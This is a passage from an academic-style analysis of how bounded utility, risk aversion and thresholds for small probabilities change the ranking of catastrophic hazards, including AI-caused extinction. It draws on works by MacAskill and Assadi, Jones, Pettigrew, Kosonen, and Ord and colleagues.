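Bounded utility can lower extinction's rank or widen its lead, depending on what the bound applies to. If it limits how much any single loss can count, hazard D can fall from first place to last. D's lead over A, B and C may grow if the bound instead limits how good the whole future can be, because a disaster that leaves a vast future intact then hardly matters.

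### A curve that levels off

A measure of value is bounded if it approaches a ceiling however many lives are added. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi add up everyone's wellbeing and then apply a function that always rises but never passes an upper limit. For $x$ equally good lives and a ceiling of $B$, one such function is:

$$u(x) = \frac{Bx}{B+x}$$

The curve starts as an almost straight line, with each life adding about one unit. It reaches half the ceiling at $B$ lives and nine-tenths at $9B$, then becomes nearly flat. If the ceiling is $10^{12}$, a future with $10^{16}$ lives scores only 1% more than one with $10^{14}$.

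Russell separates two possible meanings of that small difference. One is that value itself is bounded, so the larger future is only slightly better. The other is that the larger future is 100 times better, but people shouldn't take much extra risk to get it. The ceiling then applies only to the utility they use to weigh risks. Both readings give the same ranking of hazards, but the second requires a justification for so much caution.

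Beckstead and Thomas show how extreme this caution can be, even at ordinary odds. Suppose a coin toss gives you either $10^{10}$ years of happy life or an hour of misery. Someone offers to raise the prize to $10^{80}$ years if you accept one more second of misery when you lose. If $10^{10}$ years already brings your utility close enough to its upper bound, you should refuse.

### A cap on each loss

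The simplest bound is a cap that counts every loss above a certain size as if it were exactly that size. The top level of the expert survey's severity scale works this way, but here the cap is high enough to leave A, B and C unchanged. A hazard with probability $p$ that would cost $N$ lives has an expected loss of:

$$p \times \min(N, B)$$

| Hazard | No cap | Cap of $10^{12}$ lives | Cap of $10^{10}$ lives |
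|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| B | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| C | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| D | $10^{10}$ | 1 million | 10,000 |

D comes first with the higher cap and last with the lower one. Since no hazard's expected loss can exceed $pB$, a hazard can never outrank a rival with expected loss $L$ if:

$$p < \frac{L}{B}$$

Against C, this minimum probability is 1 in 2 million with a cap of $10^{12}$ and 1 in 20,000 with a cap of $10^{10}$. Future lives beyond the cap add no utility, so replacing $10^{16}$ with Bostrom's $10^{52}$ doesn't change either probability.

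As with background risk, the lower cap puts D last only because D is so improbable. If AI had a 3% chance of causing extinction, the expected loss would still be 300 million lives, 600 times that of C.

### Choosing a cap

D overtakes C when the cap passes $5 \times 10^{11}$ lives, so the order depends on whether there is a good reason to set the cap above or below that figure. Wanting to avoid fanaticism is a reason to have a cap, but any finite cap would avoid it.

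One could infer the cap from people's judgements about risk, by asking what chance of extinction they consider as bad as 100 million certain deaths. An answer of 1% implies a cap of $10^{10}$ lives, and an answer of 1 in 10,000 implies $10^{12}$. However, anyone who answers has already ranked extinction against another hazard, so the cap adds nothing to their opinion.

It may be better to judge a cap by what it implies about good futures. With 8 billion people alive today, a cap of $10^{10}$ means that all future generations together can matter only a quarter as much as the present one. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives. They think that, intuitively, no future is good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. On this view, the best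 possible future is at most 1,000 times as good as the utopia.

This intuition supports a cap, but not a low one. If the utopia lasted 1,000 years and people lived to 100, it would contain $10^{12}$ lives. A cap of $5 \times 10^{11}$ would imply that the second 500 years added nothing. Anyone who thinks those years would add something needs a higher cap, and D then ranks first.

### What the ceiling applies to

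A cap on losses also leads to strange choices between disasters. With a cap of $10^{10}$ lives, a 99% chance of losing $10^{16}$ lives counts as better than losing $10^{10}$ for certain. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful of limits on how bad things can be, because each further year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad than the last.

Extinction mostly prevents good lives, so the limit is arguably on how good things can be. In that case, the curve should apply to the whole future instead of to each loss separately. With $10^{16}$ lives to come, humanity is far along the flat part of the curve. Losing 100 million lives barely changes its position, while extinction takes it to zero.

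The table below uses the formula for $u(x)$ with a ceiling of $10^{12}$. It includes hazard E, the 1% chance of a permanent seizure of power, treated here as the loss of 5% of the future's good lives.

| Hazard | Expected loss without a ceiling | Expected loss with a ceiling on the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| B | 50,000 | 0.0005 |
| C | 500,000 | 0.005 |
| D | $10^{10}$ | 1 million |
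| E | $5 \times 10^{12}$ | 53,000 |

D now has 200 million times the expected loss of C, up from 20,000 times. D also overtakes E, because a future that loses 5% of its lives is still close to the ceiling. For the same reason, a low ceiling on value could support Dichotomy, the claim that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best.

The calculation assumes that a vast future is certain unless D happens. If there might be no future generations even without D, humanity could still be on the steep part of the utility curve, where 100 million deaths count for much more. C overtakes D if the chance of having no future generations is above about 67%. With a ceiling of $10^{10}$, a 6% chance is enough.

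An unlikely possibility can therefore decide the order even with bounded utility, as Beckstead and Thomas show with a different example. The people of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors lived equally well, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already so close to the upper bound that helping everyone alive adds almost no utility. A plan that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, could therefore be the better choice.

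### Past and distant populations

Beckstead and Thomas's earlier objection that distant events would affect choices on Earth applies to a ceiling on the total value of the world. They argue that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty can't be trivial just because things went well in a remote galaxy long ago. Earth's past raises the same problem. Roughly 100 billion people have already lived, so a sharp cap of $10^{10}$ good lives on the world's total value might have been reached long ago, in which case even extinction would not reduce that total.

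Distant events sometimes matter under unbounded theories too, as Russell's coin game showed, but under a bounded theory they matter even in ordinary cases.

A large background population also weakens the effect of the ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi point out that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch. If there are vastly more people elsewhere in the universe than humanity will ever produce, all the hazards fall on one short stretch of the curve, and expected losses are again almost in proportion to the number of lives. With the formula above and a ceiling of $10^{12}$:

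| Good lives elsewhere | D's expected loss compared with C's |
|---|---|
| None | 200 million times |
| $10^{16}$ | 40,000 times |
| $10^{20}$ | 20,000 times |

In the last row, every expected loss is tiny, but the order and the ratios are almost the same as without a ceiling, and E is back in first place. A bounded theory can therefore give the same ranking as an unbounded one, provided the utility curve is still rising once everyone else has been counted.

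### A ceiling on good but not on bad

MacAskill and Assadi think value may have an upper limit but almost certainly has no lower one. They imagine a future in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. A technology could end civilisation painlessly before this begins, but if it fails, ten times as many beings will suffer. If that makes the outcome ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when its chance of failure is below 10%. (The paper appears to state this condition the wrong way round.) The larger hell does seem many times worse than the smaller one, even though a utopia ten times larger doesn't seem nearly ten times better.

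If utility is capped for good futures but not for bad ones, human survival can easily have negative expected value. In the earlier example, where all $10^{16}$ future lives are either good or equally bad, the chance of a good future had to be above 50% for the future to be worth having. If good futures can't be worth more than $10^{12}$ lives, that chance has to be above 99.99%. Below that, extinction counts as a gain, apart from the deaths of people now alive, and D drops to the bottom of the order.

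MacAskill and Assadi calculate that, with the resources of about $10^{22}$ star systems within reach, even a 1 in $10^{22}$ chance of the worst future could outweigh a common-sense utopia. They treat this as a problem for bounded views, not as a reason to want extinction.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists often use bounded utility for a different purpose, to describe how much people gain from becoming richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk society should accept in exchange for faster growth. (The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.) A person who consumes $c$ has a yearly utility of:

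$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

This formula matches Growiec and Prettner's except for the constant $\bar{u}$ and the use of $\gamma$ in place of $\theta$. Being dead has a utility of zero. Utility has a ceiling of $\bar{u}$ if $\gamma$ is above 1, but if $\gamma$ equals 1, the formula becomes $\bar{u} + \log c$, which has no ceiling. Jones chooses $\bar{u}$ so that a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, or about \$250,000 for an American who consumes \$40,000 a year. With $\gamma = 2$ and present consumption set at 1, utility is 6 today and cannot rise above 7.

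In the simplest version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. With $\gamma = 1$, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With $\gamma = 2$, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't start in either case.

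Jones also considers a risk that society takes only once, when it adopts AI. The highest risk worth accepting is:

| $\gamma$ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With $\gamma = 2$, even infinite wealth raises yearly utility only from 6 to 7. This gain is a seventh of the new level, so it would justify a 14% extinction risk if consumption otherwise stayed the same. But ordinary growth would eventually provide half of the gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

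The ceiling on utility moves extinction up the order here because it limits the benefits of AI without making death any less bad. Suppose we add a ban on AI to the list of hazards and count the lost growth as its harm. The ban is worse than a 10% chance of extinction when $\gamma = 1.01$, but about half as bad when $\gamma = 2$. The ceiling doesn't move extinction above B or C, because those hazards also kill people. In Jones's model, the certain death of 10% of the population is no better than a 10% chance of extinction, though he says many people would disagree.

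The ceiling on utility also doesn't reduce the value of living longer. With $\gamma = 2$, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Giving more weight to the future widens the gap. In one example with infinite consumption, the acceptable risk is 3% if the death rate stays the same and 91% if it halves.

Growiec and Prettner warn that this kind of curve uses the same parameter to describe how people spread their consumption over time and how willing humanity should be to risk extinction. We might learn little about that willingness from evidence about saving and spending.

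### Risk aversion and bad futures

Risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, needs no ceiling. It gives extra weight to worse outcomes by applying a function $r$ to the probabilities:

$$\sum_x \left[r(P_{\geq x}) - r(P_{>x})\right] u(x)$$

$P_{\geq x}$ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as $x$, and $P_{>x}$ is the chance of a better one. With $r(p) = p^2$, which represents moderate risk aversion, a small chance of the worst outcome gets about twice its usual weight. If we assess each hazard separately, the expected losses from B, C and D nearly double and the expected loss from A is unchanged. The order is still D, C, A, B.

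The result can be very different if some long futures would be worse than extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew compares four futures, measured in years of extremely happy life. The last column applies $r(p) = p^2$ to Pettigrew's probabilities.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
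| Long and happy | $10^{19}$ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Middling | $10^{11}$ | About 99% | About 98% |
| Extinction within a century | $10^{4}$ | 1% | About 2% |
| Long and miserable | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million |

Cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 makes the other three futures slightly more likely, in proportion to their probabilities. By ordinary expected utility, this gains about a billion happy life-years, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. With the weights in the table, the miserable future counts 2,000 times as much as the happy one, so raising the chance of extinction is better than lowering it. Pettigrew doesn't say whether we should accept this conclusion or reject the moral assumptions that lead to it.

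The reversal depends on a long happy future being very unlikely. If its probability rose above about 1%, and it remained 100 times as likely as a long miserable future, the same risk function would favour preventing extinction. Pettigrew's *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) reports that Buchak uses her theory to argue for averting extinction over improving the health of people today. She also thinks improving their health should come before raising the chance of a wonderful future. A risk-averse person can therefore rank extinction very high or very low, depending largely on whether they think it is the worst thing that could happen.

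Pettigrew thinks moral choices should reflect the attitudes to risk of everyone they affect, with extra weight for the cautious. For example, a lead hiker who can't consult the others on the rope should turn back in bad weather if some of them would want to. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain this case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That duty would still allow a doctor to perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has consented, even if the doctor doesn't know how cautious the patient is.

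Future people make Pettigrew's rule harder to follow, because our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a cautious child now, whose happiness would be uncertain, or a daring child later, whose life would be secure but merely satisfactory. Each child's attitude to risk favours having the other child, so whichever one the parent has, the rule implies that they should have had the other.

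Even a very risk-averse person has better options than hastening extinction. If the chance of a miserable future falls by a given amount, it is better for that probability to go to a happy or middling future than to extinction. People could work against permanent totalitarianism, for example, which would also help those alive today. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that any realistic attempt to cause extinction, such as building bioweapons or rushing to build dangerous AI, could fail and leave the survivors in the kind of future it was supposed to prevent.

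## What do probability floors do to the order?

People who distrust very small probabilities follow one of two rules, which have opposite effects on extinction's expected harm. A discount threshold treats any probability below it as zero. An error floor raises any lower estimate to the floor, because the analysis behind the estimate may be wrong. Hazard D's one-in-a-million probability is low enough for either rule to change, while A, B and C are much too likely to be affected.

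| Rule | Probability used for D | Expected loss, present lives only | Expected loss with $10^{16}$ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1 in a million | 8,000 (last) | $10^{10}$ (first) |
| Discount threshold of $10^{-7}$ | 1 in a million | 8,000 (last) | $10^{10}$ (first) |
| Discount threshold of $10^{-5}$ | 0 | 0 (last) | 0 (last) |
| Error floor of $10^{-4}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 (first) | $10^{12}$ (first) |

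A threshold of $10^{-5}$ removes D from the list, however large the future is. An error floor of $10^{-4}$ puts D first even for someone who gives no weight to future lives, because D's 800,000 expected deaths exceed C's 500,000.

### The case for ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small probabilities as a solution to the St Petersburg game, which works like Russell's coin game but pays dollars instead of creating lives. The player wins \$2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, \$4 if it comes on the second, and twice as much for each further toss. Each possible result adds \$1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. If the player ignores every result less likely than 1 in 2 quadrillion, only the first 50 results count and the game is worth about \$50.

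*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses two modern defenders of this idea. Bradley Monton thinks people should ignore very small probabilities to avoid fanaticism, while Nicholas Smith thinks they may but don't have to. On Smith's view, it could be rational for one person to leave D off the list and for another to put it first.

Supporters have proposed very different thresholds:

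| Who | Threshold | Reason | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day | Removes it |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying on a given day | Removes it |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | Leaves it in place |

Monton's threshold would keep D on the list even if D were a billion times less likely. He thinks the choice of threshold is subjective within reason, so the theory doesn't determine which of these rankings is correct.

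The first two thresholds come from risks people ignore for a single day. But a man who faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every day for a year has a 3.6% chance of dying that year, and he would be unwise to ignore that. Smith and Monton therefore say people should assess similar choices together and stop discounting the risk if the total probability is above the threshold.

Discounting matters much less for real estimates of extinction from AI. Even with Buffon's threshold, only one of the estimates listed earlier would fall below it, Yann LeCun's of under 0.01%.

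### How to divide the outcomes

Kosonen calls the simplest version of the idea naive discounting. It drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes.

A 2 in 100,000 chance that AI causes extinction is twice a threshold of $10^{-5}$. But if an analyst splits this risk into 20 equally likely pathways, each has a probability of one in a million, so the threshold excludes all 20. The threshold excludes even a 3% risk if the analyst treats extinction on each day of the century as a separate outcome, because each day's share is about 1 in 1.2 million. It would also exclude Hazard C if an analyst divided its 0.5% equally among more than 500 pathways.

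Grouping outcomes by how good or bad they are doesn't solve this. Extinction on Tuesday is slightly better than extinction on Monday, since people live a day longer, so the two would still count as separate outcomes.

Naive discounting also implies that removing D for free is no better than leaving it in place. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties would fix this case, but Kosonen shows that similar mistakes arise in more complicated cases.

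She finds tail discounting more plausible. It orders the possible outcomes from worst to best, then ignores a small slice of probability at each end. How finely the analyst divides the outcomes makes no difference, because splitting an outcome doesn't change its place in the order.

If D were the only possible cause of extinction and nothing could be worse, a slice of $10^{-5}$ at the bad end would contain all of D's extinction risk. But if other causes give extinction a probability of at least $10^{-5}$, they fill the slice, and the extra one-in-a-million chance from D counts in full. Toby Ord's estimate of total natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, would be enough if a tenth of it were extinction risk. Kosonen adds that the future could well be worse than extinction, for example because people and animals suffer, and such futures would also fill the slice.

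This is an odd reason to keep D on the list. If humanity eliminated every other cause of extinction and every fate worse than extinction, D would drop off the list, even though it would be just as likely and just as bad as before.

### Is the remaining future large enough?

A discount threshold might also exclude the largest futures from the calculation, such as those with space settlement or digital minds. Kosonen replies that a future on Earth would be enough to rank D above C. If 11 billion people were alive at any time, each living for 80 years, a million more years would bring 140 trillion lives. D's expected loss would then be 140 million lives, 280 times that of C. Humanity would have to last only about 3,600 years for D's expected loss to equal C's, provided that D's probability is above the threshold.

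Kosonen also considers a donor with \$10,000, enough to save 2.5 lives with bednets. The table, based mainly on Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, shows how large the future would have to be for other uses of the money to do as much good as bednets.

| Spending | Cut in the risk of catastrophe | Future lives needed | Expected survival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
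| Preparing for pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Finding asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

A 0.38% risk of extinction every year, or about 31% per century, still leaves an expected survival of 265 years. The first 2,000 years account for 264 of those 265 expected years, so very long futures hardly matter at that level of risk. The argument for AI safety therefore doesn't depend on an unlikely future, though it still depends on Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what the money would achieve.

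Under naive discounting, a threshold can exclude the vast future from the calculation while keeping the hazard. In the earlier example, someone gives a 1% chance to a future of $10^{16}$ lives and otherwise expects a 20% risk every century. A threshold of $10^{-7}$ keeps D, but the chance that D happens and destroys the vast future is only $10^{-8}$. If this person treats that as a separate outcome, they will ignore it, and D's expected loss will fall from about 100 million lives to about 50,000, the same as B's. Under tail discounting, the vast future would still count because its probability of 1% is far above the threshold.

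### The hazard or the action

So far the threshold has applied to the hazard's probability. Someone could instead apply it to the probability that an action makes a difference, which is usually far smaller.

| Probability | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction: 3% | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| \$1 billion of AI safety work prevents a catastrophe: 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
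| Hazard D happens: 1 in a million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| \$10,000 of AI safety work prevents a catastrophe: 1 in 10 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| \$10,000 spent on finding asteroids prevents extinction: 1 in 33,000 trillion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

A person who uses Condorcet's threshold could therefore rank extinction first among hazards and still think giving \$10,000 to prevent it is pointless.

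Kosonen objects that ignoring tiny probabilities can keep a group from preventing a disaster it could almost certainly prevent. She imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it. If 5 million of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But if each operator ignores a one-in-a-million chance and firing costs a little, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

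Discounting leads to disasters like the asteroid unless people judge their efforts together, as many voters do. But if they judge them together, a donor can no longer dismiss work on extinction because one donation is small. Kosonen therefore concludes that the objection fails whether or not people judge their efforts together.

The collective rule relies on a probability that depends mostly on other people's choices, and someone who judges actions only by their results may see no reason to care about it. The total can also be too small. The \$1 billion in the table reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. D stays below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds however many people help.

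Applying the threshold to actions also brings back the problem of how to divide the possibilities. In another of Kosonen's examples, two space programmes could extend humanity's remaining life beyond 1 billion years:

| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| Second | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| Third | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
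| Fourth | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is better if the second event happens and just as good otherwise. Suppose we group events with the same result and set the threshold just above 2%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. Each programme's chance of 5 billion years is then too small to count. That leaves a 3% chance of 2 billion years with Programme 1 and a 4% chance with Programme 2, so under the rule we choose Programme 2.

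### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that guarantees a person a loss, even though they want to make each trade. People who ignore probabilities below a threshold are vulnerable to money pumps because a probability can cross that threshold as they learn more.

Suppose someone ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000. They own a ticket that, if a coin lands heads, has a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of saving a billion lives. Before the toss, the ticket's overall chance of saving anyone is 0.75 in 100,000, so they ignore it. They will therefore pay a small fee to swap the ticket for one that saves 1,000 lives if the coin lands heads. If it does land heads, the original ticket's chance rises to 1.5 in 100,000. They now value that ticket at 15,000 expected lives, so they will pay another fee to swap back, and will have paid twice to own the ticket they started with. If the coin lands tails,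 neither ticket saves anyone, and they have still paid the first fee.

A person who expected the second trade could refuse the first, or could decide in advance never to swap back. Kosonen examines several policies of this kind for a more general money pump and concludes that each either fails in some version of it or has unacceptable implications elsewhere. However, she notes that people who put no upper limit on utility can also be vulnerable to money pumps, even if they don't ignore any small probabilities. This weakens the objection as a reason to prefer ordinary expected value, which ranks D first.

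### When the estimate may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue for correcting small probabilities upwards. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. Write $q$ for the report's figure, $f$ for the chance that its argument is flawed, and $c$ for the chance of catastrophe if it is. The full probability is:

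$$(1-f)\,q + f\,c$$

If $f$ and $c$ are both 1 in 1,000, the probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers don't require retraction. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

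A safety report on a particle accelerator in New York shows how easily such mistakes can matter. Some people feared that the machine could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, and physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. The machine had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The report treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion.

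Once an estimate is far below the chance of catastrophe through error, lowering it further barely changes the corrected figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same two chances of 1 in 1,000, the corrected figure would still be about one in a million. Monton's threshold would remove the risk before the correction but not after it. The correction should come first, because a person who thinks an estimate may be wrong doesn't believe the uncorrected figure.

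For hazard D, suppose the one-in-a-million figure comes from a safety analysis of an AI system.

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Chance of extinction if it is | Corrected probability | Expected loss, present lives | Place of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2 in a million | 16,000 | Last |
| 1% | 0.1% | 11 in a million | 88,000 | Third |
| 1% | 1% | 101 in a million | 808,000 | First |
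| 10% | 1% | 1,001 in a million | 8 million | First |

The third row corresponds to an error floor of $10^{-4}$. Adding the same 1 in 10,000 to C's probability of 0.5% would barely change it. But D's place in the order now depends on the chance of extinction if the analysis is flawed, which Ord and colleagues say is the hardest part to estimate. If the analysis has a 1% chance of being flawed, D overtakes C when the chance of extinction given a flaw passes about 0.6%.

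Better evidence can lower the floor. If two independent analyses each have a 1% chance of being flawed, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are. With a 1% chance of extinction in that case, D's corrected probability is 2 in a million, and D ranks last again when only present lives count. Repeating the first analysis would help less, because the repeat could share its mistakes.

The correction also lowers high estimates. Someone might put the risk at 95% but see a 10% chance that their argument is flawed, in which case they would put the risk at 10%. They should lower their estimate to about 87%, and extinction would still rank first.

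### Does this inflate every remote risk?

If no argument is perfectly reliable, nothing can have a negligible chance of destroying the world. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would therefore forbid people even to drop a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

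That answer works for choices but less well for a ranking. Suppose an analyst lists 100 far-fetched ways AI could cause extinction and gives each a floor of 1 in 10,000. Each would rank above C on present lives alone, and if they were independent, together they would make extinction about 1% likely. The analyst could raise the total just by thinking of more. All 100 would also tie, even if one were a million times more plausible than another.

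A single floor for every hazard is therefore hard to defend. The formula doesn't require one, since the chance of a flaw and the danger a flaw would bring differ from case to case. People can trust a figure of one in 10 million for a lottery because they understand how the draw works. They may have no such reason to trust a figure that low for a new kind of AI system.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection to taking unlikely disasters seriously when the stakes are high enough. It argues that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That is true of most published estimates, including the 3% from forecasters, but it doesn't answer the objection for anyone who thinks AI's risk is as low as D's.

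### Floors that surveys create

A survey's format can create an unintended floor. If respondents have to divide 100 whole points among several outcomes, the smallest nonzero probability they can give is 1%. Someone who thinks an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance must choose between zero and a figure 10,000 times too high. Rounding down removes D from the list, as a discount threshold would, while rounding up works like an error floor and makes D's expected loss 80 million present lives, 160 times that of C.

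Averaging the answers doesn't remove the problem. If 159 experts enter 0% and one enters 1%, the average is 1 in 16,000, the probability at which extinction ties with C when only present lives are counted. One person's choice of how to round could therefore decide the order. A median would avoid this, but it would be zero and would hide any concern below 1%. Asking for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", would let experts report probabilities below 1%.

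The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues used this general format, but it is unclear from the description of the method whether experts could enter fractions of a percentage point. If they couldn't, the only way to give an estimate as low as the 0.01–0.35% from forecasting tournaments would have been to enter zero.

However, rounding to whole percentage points can't by itself explain the panel's high estimates of catastrophe. The lowest estimates were above 5%, even with extra safeguards, and rounding every expert's answer up to the next whole point would have added less than one percentage point to any average. Rounding would matter much more in a survey that asked about extinction separately, because many respondents might want to give a figure well below 1%.
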